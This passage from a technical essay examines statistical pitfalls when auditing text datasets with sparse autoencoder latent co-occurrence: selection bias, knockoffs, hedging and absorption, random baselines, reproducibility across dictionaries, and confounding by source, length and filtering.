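Selecting pairs for high scores also affects verified NPMI. Jiang and colleagues had their judge read a subset of the documents they had searched, so if two concepts overlapped unusually often in those documents by chance, the judge would see that overlap too. The random comparison pairs had no such advantage, because nobody had selected them for a high score. The advantage is probably too small to explain the gap between the selected and random pairs, but having the judge read documents that the search had not used would have avoided the issue without any more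 judgements.

An auditor can search one sample, fix the list of pairs, the labels and the cut-offs, and then measure the pairs in a held-out sample. Text is usually plentiful, so the auditor can draw another 5,000 documents rather than split the first 5,000. Selection doesn't inflate the estimates from the held-out sample, and the number of tests falls from 1.9 billion to the length of the list. With 500 pairs, even the Bonferroni correction requires only a p-value below 0.0001.

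The estimates can still be imprecise. If one latent fires in 50 of the new documents and the other fires in 16 of those, the 95% interval for the overlap runs from about 21% to 46%. Reporting the interval shows that the pair's exact rank means little.

The same precaution applies to labels, because an auditor who writes several for a latent and keeps the one with the best score will overestimate how good that label is. Carlson sets aside 10% to 20% of the texts for scoring labels and recommends a statistical correction when researchers choose the best of several labels.

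Testing on held-out data doesn't remove errors that recur in each sample. A latent that fires on the word "black" will do so in the new documents, a biased judge will make the same mistakes, and a difference between long and short texts will still be there. If copies of one web page appear in both samples, chance correlations in the first can also reappear in the second, so it is safer to put near-copies and texts from the same thread in the same sample. The new sample also stops being held out once the auditor changes the labels or cut-offs after seeing the results.

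Fresh data from the same source also can't show how editing a model's activations would change its output. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, chose latents using 7,063 prompts and evaluated them on another 1,755. They proved that the statistics used to choose latents generally don't determine the effect of such edits. In one illustration, switching off the top-ranked latent barely changed the probability that Gemma 2 9B would answer "Turkish" to a question about Turkey's language, while switching off the 23rd-ranked latent raised that probability from 35% to 40%.

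### Statistical tests designed for latents

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied model-X knockoffs to SAE latents to find which ones carry information about whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a latent that has the same correlations with the other latents but no information about the outcome beyond what the real latents provide. If a latent is no more useful than its knockoff for predicting the outcome, there is no reason to select it.

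Enkhbayar took the 512 most active of 32,768 latents from Pythia-70M, a small language model, and recorded them on 4,096 sentences. A classifier then received all 512 latents and their 512 knockoffs. Each latent's score, $W_j$, is the size of its weight in the classifier minus the size of its knockoff's weight. A useless latent is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it, so the large negative scores indicate how many large positive scores are due to chance. The method picks the smallest threshold $t$ for which

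$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le q$$

With $q$ at 10%, it selected 129 latents, which means that at most 11 had equally large negative scores.

The guarantee depends on how well the knockoffs imitate the latents. Enkhbayar generated them from a normal distribution, but latents are never negative and are often exactly zero, so the imitation is imperfect. Enkhbayar also goes too far in concluding that the other 75% of latents are noise or spurious. Failing to pass a threshold is weak evidence that a latent has no signal, and a latent can fail because another latent carries the same information.

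Carlson's framework is closer to the correlation search because it uses the same yes/no table of latents. It tests whether each latent fires more often in one group of texts than in another, such as answers from people who did or didn't receive some information. It can limit the chance of $k$ or more false finds, rather than the chance of even one. To set the threshold, the procedure gives each text a random weight, recalculates the statistics for all latents, and records the $k$-th largest. After many repetitions, the 95th percentile of these values becomes the first threshold. The same random weights apply to every latent, so the procedure accounts for dependence between latents without assuming its form.

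Carlson reanalysed several experiments in economics, using latents from a Gemma model. The table shows how many latents passed at the 5% level.

| Texts | Number of texts | Latents tested | Found, allowing no false finds | Found, allowing up to four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations of inflation, after reading an expert's account | 758 | 5,420 | 106 | 162 |
| Explanations of inflation, after reading a news article | 673 | 5,548 | 3 | 17 |
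| Guesses at why someone opposed defunding the police | 879 | 4,697 | 5 | 15 |

In the second row, tolerating a few errors increased the number of finds from three to 17. The original three were uninformative, such as a latent for "a" or "an" before "result", but the 17 included latents for supply and demand. Small samples can be enough when the effects are large. In another experiment, 128 latents passed with only 138 workplace emails. Several reflected that people with access to ChatGPT more often wrote "I hope this email finds you well".

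Carlson also suggests a placebo test, in which researchers assign the texts to groups at random and run the whole analysis. Any findings must be false, so too many of them show that the error control has failed. In the police experiment, it failed only when $k$ was above 1,700. Running a correlation search on a swapped table would serve the same purpose.

Both methods test latents against an outcome fixed in advance, so they would have to be adapted to test pairs of latents. To use knockoffs, an auditor would have to treat each latent in turn as the outcome and test all the others against it. This would test whether two latents are linked given every other latent, rather than whether they co-occur. It could help separate direct links from indirect ones, but it would show no link between two latents that each have an exact duplicate, because the duplicates already supply the same information.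 Estimates of the correlations among 65,536 latents from 5,000 documents would also be very unreliable, which is why Enkhbayar reduced the number of latents to 512.

Carlson's method depends much less on the number of tests, but it relies on a normal approximation that works poorly for rare events. When two latents have an expected overlap of only 0.5 documents, the overlap is far from normally distributed, so rare pairs need exact calculations. In Carlson's experiments, researchers assigned people to groups at random, so a difference between the groups is an effect of the treatment. Nobody assigns latents to documents at random, so rejecting independence for a pair shows that the two latents are associated, but not why.

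### What 954 standard deviations rule out

In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) report some of the most extreme significance figures for co-occurring latents. They passed 50,000 Pile documents through Gemma 2 2B and recorded which of about 16,000 latents at layer 12 fired in the same 256-token block. They used at most four blocks from each document and counted a latent as firing only if its value exceeded 1.

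They scored each pair in several ways, of which the phi coefficient worked best. It is the ordinary correlation between two columns of ones and zeros:

$$\phi(i,j) = \frac{p(i,j) - p(i)\,p(j)}{\sqrt{p(i)\,\big(1 - p(i)\big)\,p(j)\,\big(1 - p(j)\big)}}$$

Here $p(i)$ and $p(j)$ are the shares of blocks in which each latent fires, and $p(i,j)$ is the share in which both fire. Phi is much less biased towards rare pairs than NPMI is. Consider three pairs of latents in 5,000 documents. In the first pair, each latent fires in 5 documents and both fire in 1 of them. In the second, each fires in 50 and both fire in 16. In the third, each fires in 1,000 and both fire in 669. All three pairs have an NPMI of about 0.6, but their phi coefficients are 0.20, 0.31 and 0.59.

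Li and colleagues used these scores to group latents that tend to fire together into what they call lobes. One lobe was active mostly on code and mathematics. They then asked whether latents in the same lobe also have similar directions in the SAE's decoder. The null hypothesis was that latents that fire together are spread evenly through the space of directions.

They tested this in two ways. First, they grouped the latents again, this time by direction, and measured how well the two groupings agreed. The agreement was 954 standard deviations above what they got after shuffling the direction-based group labels. Second, they trained a classifier to predict a latent's lobe from its direction. Its accuracy on held-out latents was 74 standard deviations above that of classifiers trained on random directions.

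These results reject the hypothesis that co-occurrence and direction are unrelated across the dictionary as a whole. They don't test whether any particular pair of latents co-occurs more than chance predicts. The shuffles left the co-occurrence counts unchanged, so a lobe could contain thousands of pairs that co-occur only by chance without affecting either figure much. The figure of 954 standard deviations also doesn't show that the link is strong, because chance agreement between two groupings of about 16,000 latents varies so little that even a modest link would lie many standard deviations away from it.

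The null hypothesis was also easy to reject, because random directions lack any structure that training gives an SAE. Rejecting it shows only that some structure exists. A harder test would compare the result with that for an SAE trained on a random network. The paper's appendix also reports that latents with more similar directions tend to have higher phi coefficients, which may be its most useful result for an auditor. Some of the co-occurrence found in a search could therefore come from how the dictionary divides up activations, and a null model that shuffles documents would not reveal this.

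## Could the feature dictionary create or hide the correlation?

Two columns of the table can correlate because of how training divided the reader model's activations into latents. One latent may respond to two concepts, or several latents may share one concept, and either fault changes which pairs look correlated.

### Hedging: two concepts in one latent

Hedging is the mixing of correlated features into a single latent. Suppose activations have one direction for maths and another, at right angles to it, for hope. Each has strength 1 when its concept is present, and hope is present on 30% of the tokens that involve maths. The SAE has a latent for maths but cannot represent hope separately, because it has too few latents or because too few may fire at once. If the maths latent points purely towards maths, the reconstruction misses hope every time, and the average squared error on maths tokens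 is 0.3. If its direction also includes 0.3 of hope, the error falls to

$$0.7 \times 0.3^2 + 0.3 \times 0.7^2 = 0.21$$

Training rewards the lower error, so the latent ends up pointing partly towards hope.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, demonstrated this with artificial activations built from five known features. On average two features were present at a time, and the fifth feature was positively correlated with the other four. An SAE with an average of two active latents recovered all five directions. They then started another SAE at the correct directions but allowed only 1.8 active latents on average. Training added some of the fifth feature's direction to each of the other four latents. When the fifth feature instead tended to be absent while the others were present, training subtracted some of its direction from those four latents.

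You can't detect this fault from reconstruction error. In a larger test with 50 features, of which 11 were present on average, an SAE limited to five active latents had an error of 2.73. A dictionary with the correct directions and the same limit had an error of 4.88, so the wrong dictionary looked better. Too high a limit also caused mixing but left many latents correct, whereas too low a limit affected all of them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most commonly used SAEs have too few active latents.

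Hedging can create a false correlation. Suppose maths and hope each occur in 50 of 5,000 documents, but never in the same one. If the maths latent fires in all 50 maths documents and also in 20 of the hope documents, the two latents share those 20 and have an NPMI of 0.61, just enough to pass the search's cut-off. How hedging mixes features depends on the data used to train the SAE, which for Goodfire's was chats, so a link that is common in chats could appear in the results for court rulings that don't contain it. The same-token filter would probably remove many of these pairs, since the maths latent fires on the tokens that express hope. A judge reading the 20 hope documents would also find no maths in them.

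Negative mixing is harder to catch because it can hide a correlation. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a "French poetry" latent that contains a negative amount of "Harry Potter". In a French poem about Harry Potter, the Harry Potter part might keep the French poetry latent from firing. If this happens in practice, the search would tend to miss combinations that were rare in the SAE's training data, which are often the ones an auditor would find most surprising.

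### Absorption and splitting: one concept in several latents

Every text about golden retrievers is also about dogs. An SAE could represent such a text with two active latents, "dogs" and "golden retrievers". But if the retriever latent's direction includes the dog direction, that latent alone gives the same reconstruction. Training rewards sparsity, so it favours the version with one active latent. As a result of this effect, called absorption, the "dogs" latent fires for every dog except golden retrievers, and its label doesn't mention the exception.

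Absorption can make a true pair look unrelated. Suppose that 100 of 5,000 documents mention dogs, 100 are adverts, and 51 are both, which gives an NPMI of 0.71. Of the documents that mention dogs, 60 are about golden retrievers, and 50 of those are adverts. If a "golden retriever" latent fires in those 60 documents in place of the "dogs" latent, the "dogs" latent fires in only the other 40, one of which is an advert. We would expect 0.8 adverts among those 40 by chance, so the NPMI falls to 0.03.

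In this example the search would still find the link, because the retriever latent has an NPMI of 0.81 with adverts. A link spread over dozens of breeds, each with its own rare latent, would be easier to miss. Max-pooling makes a miss less likely, because the "dogs" latent needs to fire on only one token in the document.

Splitting occurs when training divides one concept among several latents. If those latents fire in the same documents, they correlate trivially. A pair of them could still pass the label filter if their labels are dissimilar, such as "polite closing phrases" and "expressions of hope".

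Splitting can also weaken a real correlation. Suppose maths and hope each occur in 100 of 5,000 documents and occur together in 80, which gives an NPMI of 0.89. If ten latents each cover a different tenth of the maths documents, each fires in ten documents, eight of which also contain hope. Each latent's NPMI with hope is then 0.57, so none passes the cut-off. A minimum frequency of 50 documents would also remove all ten, whatever their NPMI. An auditor could merge latents with similar labels before counting, so that the group fires whenever any member does. However, a large group would also collect all its members' false alarms.

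### How much correlation can an SAE tolerate?

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, give conditions under which activations determine their underlying features. They assume that each activation is a weighted sum of feature directions with no negative weights, and they add four conditions:

- Each activation contains at most a small, fixed number of features.
- A feature that is present has, on average, a substantial weight.
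- The directions of different features are nearly at right angles.
- Any two features rarely occur in the same activation.

The last condition is the important one for correlations. If $P(j \mid i)$ is the share of activations with feature $i$ that also contain feature $j$, and $n$ is the number of features, it requires

$$\max_{i \neq j} P(j \mid i) \ll \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Chen and colleagues prove that any other dictionary that meets these favourable conditions and fits the activations either contains approximately the same directions or splits some of them into parts.

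The evidence that recovery fails above the threshold comes from a simulation, not from the theorem. The simulation had 256 features, which puts the threshold at 1/16, or about 6%. The share of features that the SAE recovered fell sharply as co-occurrence approached this level. The simulation used random feature directions and the researchers' own training method, so other SAEs might fail at a different point.

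Real activations almost certainly violate the condition. With 65,536 features, the threshold is 1/256, or about 0.4%. A feature present on 1% of tokens would exceed it without being correlated with anything, because it would also be present on about 1% of the tokens that have any other feature. The theorem therefore gives an auditor no assurance about a real dictionary. The condition applies only to features in the same activation, so a correlation between two concepts at opposite ends of a document may not violate it, but it still can, because an activation also carries information about earlier text.

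Correlations may shape the activations before anyone trains an SAE on them. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, studied this with small autoencoders that compressed lists of words. Each list recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a passage of text. The estimate for word $i$ is

$$\hat{x}_i = \max\Big(0,\; s_i\,x_i + b_i + \sum_{j \neq i} o_{ij}\,x_j\Big)$$

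where $x_i$ is 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is not, $s_i$ is the squared length of the word's direction, $o_{ij}$ is the overlap (dot product) between the directions of words $i$ and $j$, and $b_i$ is an offset. The sum is interference from other words. Researchers have usually treated interference as noise that a network should minimise, but it helps when words are correlated. Seeing "December" raises the estimate for "Christmas", which is usually correct. Training therefore gave words that occur together overlapping directions. The months formed a circle, with seasonal words near their months.

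Words also formed clusters by topic when the autoencoder had to compress the list to 200 numbers. The clusters weakened when it could use 800 numbers, but returned when training penalised large weights, which is common when training language models. If language models arrange their features similarly, a "Christmas" latent may receive a weak signal from texts that mention only December. The SAE's firing threshold should remove most of this signal, but perhaps not all.

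Similar directions alone don't show that a correlation between two latents is an artefact of the dictionary. Li and colleagues found that latents with similar directions tend to fire together, but a reader model that has learned a real link between two concepts may also give them similar directions. An auditor who discards all such pairs could therefore discard real correlations.

### What do tests with known features show?

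In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built artificial activations from 16,384 known features. Some features are correlated, and 10,880 of the 16,384 form hierarchies in which a specific feature, such as "golden retriever", can be present only if its general parent, such as "dog", is also present. Such hierarchies lead to absorption. The SAEs have only 4,096 latents because SAEs for real language models probably also have fewer latents than there are features.

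The benchmark records when each feature is present, so researchers can calculate how accurately a latent detects the feature it matches best. The best of five SAE designs reached an average F1 of about 0.88. Classifiers trained on the true labels reached 0.974 for the 4,096 most common features, so the activations contained the information needed to detect them. Allowing more latents to fire raised recall and lowered precision. Stronger correlations generally improved reconstruction but slightly reduced F1, which is what we would expect from hedging. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think hierarchy and overlap between feature directions probably did more harm than the added correlations.

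An F1 of 0.88 would be less reassuring for a search over documents. Suppose a concept occurs in 5% of documents, on 20 of their 1,000 tokens, and a latent detects it with precision and recall of 0.88. The latent then fires falsely on about 1 token in 8,300. If these errors fall at random, about 11% of the documents without the concept will contain at least one. After max-pooling and binarising, a single error marks the whole document as containing the concept, so roughly two thirds of the marked documents would be false positives. An auditor can reduce the problem by requiring a stronger activation, or firing on several tokens, before marking a document.

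The benchmark assumes that every feature is a single direction, and its creators had to choose the strength of the correlations without knowing the true values for language models. It could still provide a complete answer key, which planted correlations in natural text cannot. Researchers could group its samples into artificial documents, run the correlation search on them, and count the false finds and the misses.

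### Do trained latents beat random ones?

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, found much worse recovery in a harder artificial test, with 3,200 features in activations of only 100 numbers. When some features were far more common than others, three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, though they explained about 71% of the variation in the activations. The fourth recovered 43%. The SAEs recovered mainly the most common features. If real dictionaries do the same, they will be weakest on rare properties, which matter a great deal to an auditor looking for odd behavior.

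The researchers also trained SAEs on real activations with some parts held at or near random values. They tested whether a language model could use a latent's label to predict which texts made it fire. The best of these partly random SAEs scored 0.87, against 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. The two also had similar scores for detecting known concepts (0.69 against 0.72) and making targeted edits to a model's answers (0.73 against 0.72).

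These near-ties come mostly from a baseline whose directions could still change during training. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, but this allows a similarity of 0.6 with a meaningful direction at right angles to the start. Two random directions in these activations would typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the baseline could still learn a lot. Fully frozen versions often did worse. When the researchers froze the encoder, which determines when latents fire, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7 on the label test. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict against SAEs.

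In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model instead of the SAE. They replaced the parameters of Pythia models with random numbers and trained SAEs on the resulting activations. In many settings, labels predicted when the SAEs' latents fired about as well as they did for trained models. But the latents from randomised models were simpler and tended to fire on one or a few particular tokens, which makes them easy to label. Latents became less tied to particular tokens at later layers only in the trained models.

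A latent that detects a single word is still useful in a search over text, because a correlation between two words is a real fact about the documents. But anyone could find that correlation by counting words. An auditor could repeat the search with a randomised reader model. Pairs found in both searches probably needed no language model, and pairs found only with the trained reader would show what it adds.

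*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a general remedy for such false discoveries. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis, without correction for multiple tests, found regions of its brain that predicted the emotions in the photographs. The 2025 paper reports that, similarly, some components of an untrained language model's activations correlated with whether a film review was positive, and a simple classifier predicted this better than chance.

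The paper recommends treating an explanation of a network as a statistical estimate. This means stating what is being explained, reporting the uncertainty, and asking whether a different explanation would fit equally well. The paper also recommends running the same method on a suitable null model, such as a network with random weights, and comparing the results. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, just below 0.05. Training an SAE on each network could take a lot of computing time, since Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one graphics processor for each of theirs. Options that need less computing include shuffling the labels or randomising only one part of the network.

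The right null model depends on the claim. If an auditor claims that two concepts share documents, a permutation test on the documents is more relevant than a random network. A random network matters if the claim is about how a trained model represents the two concepts. The framework in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* excludes exploratory work, which aims to generate hypotheses. The correlation search is exploratory while it proposes pairs, but an auditor needs to test a pair before reporting it as a finding.

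### Are SAEs still useful for discovery?

Peng and colleagues, who recommend SAEs for finding unknown concepts, reply that the negative results come from tasks that start from a known concept, such as detecting it, steering a model towards it or removing knowledge of it. A classifier that uses an SAE's reconstruction is at a disadvantage because the reconstruction contains less information than the original activation. Prompting is a strong alternative to steering with SAEs, because developers train language models to follow instructions. As an example of successful discovery, Peng and colleagues cite research that used SAEs to find which concepts predict engagement with news headlines or partisanship in speeches to the US Congress.

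Checking each correlation against the text addresses much of the criticism about false finds. Even a latent with a random direction could point to a true correlation, if its label describes something a judge can look for in the text. If hedging or a wrong label produced the pair, a sound check should reject it.

The check can't detect missing pairs. If a dictionary contains only the most common features, or absorption has stopped a general latent from firing, some pairs never reach the judge. A list in which every pair is true could therefore still misrepresent the dataset, for example by showing many correlations about common topics and none about rare ones.

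Jiang and colleagues compared their selected pairs with random pairs from the same trained dictionary, which tests how they selected pairs but not whether training the SAE was worthwhile. A better test would be to run the whole search with one of the frozen baselines and count the distinct correlations that a judge confirms. If the frozen baseline did equally well, the search might still be useful, but its success would come from the counting and checking rather than from the learned features.

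### Would another dictionary find the same pair?

If a correlation is in the text, an auditor should be able to find it with more than one SAE. But two SAEs can differ greatly, even when trained on activations from the same model. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. They paired the latents and counted a pair as a close match if matching by encoder and matching by decoder gave the same partner, with cosine similarities above 0.7.

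| SAE for Gemma 2 2B | Training tokens | Same partner selected | Close match |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK (keeps the strongest latents) | 5 million | 67% | 2% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83% | 29% |
| ReLU (penalises activity) | 5 million | 76% | 28% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85% | 47% |

Weaker matches can pair latents with unrelated labels. One latent for medical topics was matched with a latent labelled as mathematical expressions, code and lists. But reconstruction was often close to the reference with far fewer than 500 million tokens, so good reconstruction doesn't show that individual latents are reproducible.

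This experiment varied the amount of training data, and different random seeds might produce even less agreement. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues published, both latents had the same position in their dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless the SAEs had started from the same random values. They also summarise earlier research in which SAEs trained on the same data with different seeds learned substantially different features. According to one of those studies, the unstable features contributed little to reconstruction or prediction.

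When Chen and colleagues trained SAEs with different seeds on a Qwen model, SAEs that penalised activity learned more consistent latents across seeds than SAEs that kept only the K strongest latents. With their own training method, latents whose strongest activations stood out most from their usual level also tended to be more consistent. An auditor with a single SAE could use the size of that gap as a rough sign of which pairs of latents to trust more.

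Repeating the search is more informative if the auditor changes one thing at a time.

| What the auditor changes | What becomes less likely if the pair survives | Why a true pair might disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | An accident of one training run | The new SAE divides the concepts differently |
| Dictionary size | Mixing caused by too few latents | A smaller dictionary lacks the concept, or a larger one splits it |
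| Layer | A peculiarity of one stage of processing | The concept is less distinct at the other layer |
| Reader model | A link learned from one model's training data | A weaker reader doesn't represent the concept well |

Comparing the confirmed concepts is better than looking for matching latents. In the BatchTopK result at 50 million tokens, 29% of latents had a close match. If matches were independent, both latents in a pair would have one only about 8% of the time. A correlation may therefore be real even if the pair doesn't reappear, as the smaller Gemma dictionary's failure on planted correlations also suggests. Reappearance is stronger evidence, but it can't replace reading the documents, because two reader models may have learned the same misleading link from similar web text.

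Small changes to a text can also change which latents fire. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) added up to five compatible adjectives, such as "yellow", to phrases such as "shovel". Typically 20% to 60% of the latents that had fired on the noun stopped firing there, although the latents for the noun should have stayed active because a yellow shovel is still a shovel. The share rose with the number of adjectives.

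Absorption could explain some of these losses, if a latent for a more specific phrase replaced a general one. But SAEs designed to reduce absorption showed similar losses, so Bolik and colleagues think absorption doesn't fully explain them. Many of the lost latents had been active at an earlier layer. Of these, about 80% had values near zero on the noun at the layer where they disappeared, which suggests that a strict cutoff between active and inactive exaggerates the change.

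These losses probably matter less for whole documents, where a latent lost on one token may fire on another. Sets of latents can also carry useful information despite the instability. When Bolik and colleagues grouped 30,000 snippets from the Pile by the overlap of their active latents, many groups had a clear theme, such as political conferences. For short texts, an auditor could paraphrase the documents in which an important pair of latents fires together and run them through the SAE again. If the latents stop firing together but the judge still finds both concepts, the original score depended on the wording.

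Searches with different dictionaries can also help estimate how many correlations the searches missed. Suppose one search yields 200 distinct, confirmed correlations, another yields 150, and 60 are in both lists. The second search found 60 of the first search's 200, or 30%. If it found 30% of all correlations, the total would be 150 / 0.3 = 500, of which the two searches together found 290. Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations from repeated captures. It assumes that the two searches miss correlations independently, but SAEs tend to miss the same rare features, so the true total would probably be higher than 500.

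## When is a real co-occurrence still misleading?

A pair of features can pass every check described so far and still mislead. The overlap may be far too large to be due to chance, the labels may be accurate, and the judge may be right about every document, but these checks don't show why the two concepts occur in the same texts.

Two co-occurrences that Jiang and colleagues highlight from the Pile show the problem. One linked question-and-answer formats with software, and the other linked biographies with category labels. When the researchers read the texts, they found that the first came from discussions in the style of Stack Exchange, a network of websites where users answer each other's questions. The second came from Wikipedia articles that included their list of categories.

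*The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) lists Stack Exchange and Wikipedia among the 22 datasets that make up the Pile. Stack Exchange supplies only 5.1% of the Pile's bytes and Wikipedia 1.5%, but the search counts documents, and theirs are short. Dividing each source's size by its average document length gives Stack Exchange about 14% of the documents and Wikipedia about 8%. Their shares of the searched sample were probably higher, because the limit of 2,048 tokens excludes most books and research papers.

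These results support the method, because the search found two real sources without any information about where the texts came from. It was a fairly easy test, since both sources are large and have a distinctive format. But the results don't show a direct link between software and the question-and-answer format. Stack Exchange determines the format, which is the same on its gardening and Buddhism sites, and its users happen to write mostly about software. Similarly, Wikipedia lists categories for rivers as well as for people.

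A judge can't catch a misleading co-occurrence when the concepts really do occur together. For the Pile, the language-model baseline proposed the pair "discussion of specific programming language features or issues" and "question-and-answer format typical of programming forums". The pair's published verified NPMI was 0.84, but the published percentages imply that, out of 1,000 documents, 188 had the first property, 190 had the second and 141 had both. Those counts give an NPMI of 0.70, and chance would produce an overlap of only 36 documents. The second label mentions programming, which probably adds to the overlap, but most of it must come from Stack Exchange and similar forums.

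### How a source creates a correlation

Suppose a sample contains 1,000 forum texts and 4,000 other texts. Features A and B each occur in 80% of the forum texts and 1% of the others, and they are independent within each group.

| Texts | Number | With A | With B | With both | NPMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum | 1,000 | 800 | 800 | 640 | 0 |
| Other | 4,000 | 40 | 40 | 0.4 | 0 |
| All | 5,000 | 840 | 840 | 640.4 | 0.74 |

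In the whole sample, each feature has a frequency of 0.168 and both occur in 0.128 of the texts, so

$$\text{NPMI} = \frac{\log(0.128 / 0.168^2)}{-\log 0.128} \approx 0.74$$

This is well above the search's cut-off of 0.6, even though B is just as common in forum texts without A as in those with it.

Calculating the score separately for each source, which is called stratifying, exposes the problem immediately. An auditor can also work out how much of a pair's excess overlap comes from differences between sources. Let $w_s$ be the share of documents from source $s$, and let $p_s$ be a frequency within that source. Then

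$$p(i,j) - p(i)\,p(j) = \sum_s w_s\big[p_s(i,j) - p_s(i)\,p_s(j)\big] + \sum_s w_s\big[p_s(i) - p(i)\big]\big[p_s(j) - p(j)\big]$$

The first sum is the excess within sources, and the second is the excess that arises because some sources contain more of both features. In the example, the first sum is 0 and the second is 0.0999, which is the entire excess. Comparison with the null models that preserve row and column totals would not necessarily reveal this, because a forum text can have the same number of active latents as any other text.

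Stratifying is less informative when a feature hardly varies within a source. Nearly every Stack Exchange text is in question-and-answer format, so the format can't correlate strongly with anything within Stack Exchange. For this pair, an auditor would learn more from software texts in other parts of the Pile, such as GitHub code and chat logs about the Ubuntu operating system. If question-and-answer formats are rare there, the correlation comes from Stack Exchange rather than from writing about software.

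Mixing sources can also hide a correlation. Suppose two sources contain 2,500 texts each. In one, feature A occurs in 1,000 texts and feature B in 100, and in the other these counts are reversed. In each source the two features share 80 texts, twice the 40 expected by chance, for an NPMI of 0.20. In the combined sample, each feature occurs in 1,100 texts and they share 160. Chance would produce 242, so NPMI is -0.12 and the features appear negatively correlated. A search that separates texts by source only for the pairs it has already returned will miss such cases.

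### How length creates a correlation

In a comment under *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders*, Jiang and colleagues say they chose max-pooling to describe a document independently of its length, but didn't thoroughly investigate other options. Max-pooling avoids one effect of length, since an average would dilute a property that appears once in a long text. But a latent still has more chances to fire in a long text.

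Suppose two unrelated latents each fire on a random 0.1% of tokens. The chance that a latent fires at least once in a text of $L$ tokens is

$$1 - 0.999^L$$

Each latent fires in 9.5% of 100-token texts and 86.5% of 2,000-token texts. In a sample with equal numbers of both, each latent fires in 48.0% of the texts. Both fire in 37.8%, compared with the 23.0% expected if they were independent, and NPMI is 0.51. If the short texts have only 20 tokens, like a brief internet comment, NPMI rises to 0.66 and the pair passes the cut-off.

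The effect is much weaker for rare latents. Two latents that fire on 0.01% of tokens get an NPMI of only 0.14 from the original mix of 100-token and 2,000-token lengths. Length alone is therefore mainly a problem for common latents, and the search's upper limit on frequency removes the most common ones.

Stratifying by length works well even with fairly broad groups. In a group that mixes texts of 1,000 and 2,000 tokens, the two latents that fire on 0.1% of tokens have an NPMI of 0.04. Another option is to take one random 100-token window from each text. Each latent then fires in 9.5% of the windows and both fire in 0.9%, so NPMI is 0. But short windows miss real links between distant parts of a text, such as a topic in the opening paragraph and a stock phrase at the end. If a pair's correlation disappears in short windows, it may come from text length or from a long-distance link, and stratifying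 by length can distinguish the two.

Some latents may respond to length itself. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, the study behind the 113 classification tasks mentioned earlier, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found one latent that separated the classes almost perfectly in four datasets, three of them about news. Its label described mathematical and programming notation, but they concluded that it was sorting the texts by length. To control for such latents, an auditor would have to cut the windows before passing them through the reader model, so that the model never processes the full text.

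### Confounders that nobody recorded

An auditor can stratify only by what the dataset records. According to *Datasheet for the Pile* (2022), the Stack Exchange portion contains the plain text of questions and responses without metadata. An auditor who treats it as a single source combines the programming sites with the gardening ones, so error messages and code might correlate within Stack Exchange only because both come from the programming sites.

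In this case a reader can get the missing information from the text, since it is usually easy to tell a gardening question from a programming one. Zhong, Keith and Field (2026) tested whether SAE latents can stand in for such hidden confounders in *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment*. They wanted to estimate the effect of a treatment on an outcome when the topic of a text influences both. For example, a news article's topic may influence which device people read it on and whether they share it.

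The experiment used 18,331 newsgroup posts with known topics, and a simulated treatment and outcome with a true effect of 2. The method used the posts but not their topics. It grouped posts with similar activations on a small SAE with 128 latents, then compared treated with untreated posts inside each group. The table shows the results when the hidden confounder was whether a post was about computers.

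| Method | Average error | Treated posts with a match |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0.153 | not applicable |
| Matching on all latents | 0.036 | 0.3% |
| Matching on latents that predict the treatment | 0.031 | 15% |

Adjustment removed more than three quarters of the error, but matching on all 128 latents discarded nearly all the data. Selecting latents first kept more data, but the confidence intervals contained the true effect in only 65% of simulations, down from 91%. In a harder test on 62,007 EU legal texts with overlapping topics, matching again had a low error but kept less than 1% of the treated texts. A more flexible statistical method that didn't discard texts still had an error of about 0.13.

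An auditor could adapt this by checking whether a pair of latents remains correlated among texts with similar values on other latents. Those other latents should exclude near-duplicates of the pair, or the adjustment would remove a real link too. Finding matching texts would also be much harder with 65,536 latents than with 128.

Zhong and colleagues stress that no one can verify from the data alone that all confounders have been measured, and that no representation of a text helps if the text doesn't contain the confounder. For instance, two contractors might write training examples in different styles and on different subjects. Style and subject will then correlate, and if the dataset doesn't record who wrote each example, the auditor may have no way to tell the two contractors' examples apart.

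Filtering can create a similar problem and remove the texts that would reveal it. Suppose a curator starts with 10,000 texts, of which 1,000 are about law and 1,000 are humorous, with no link between the two. The curator keeps every text that fits either description, which leaves 1,900. Only 100 of these are both, whereas about 526 would be if the two were independent within the filtered set. Someone who sees only the filtered set could conclude that writers avoid joking about law.

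### Four meanings of "spurious"

People would call many of these correlations spurious, but the word has several meanings. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) starts from the statistical definition, a correlation that isn't causal because it arose by chance or from a third variable. For feature correlations, it helps to separate those two cases and add two more.

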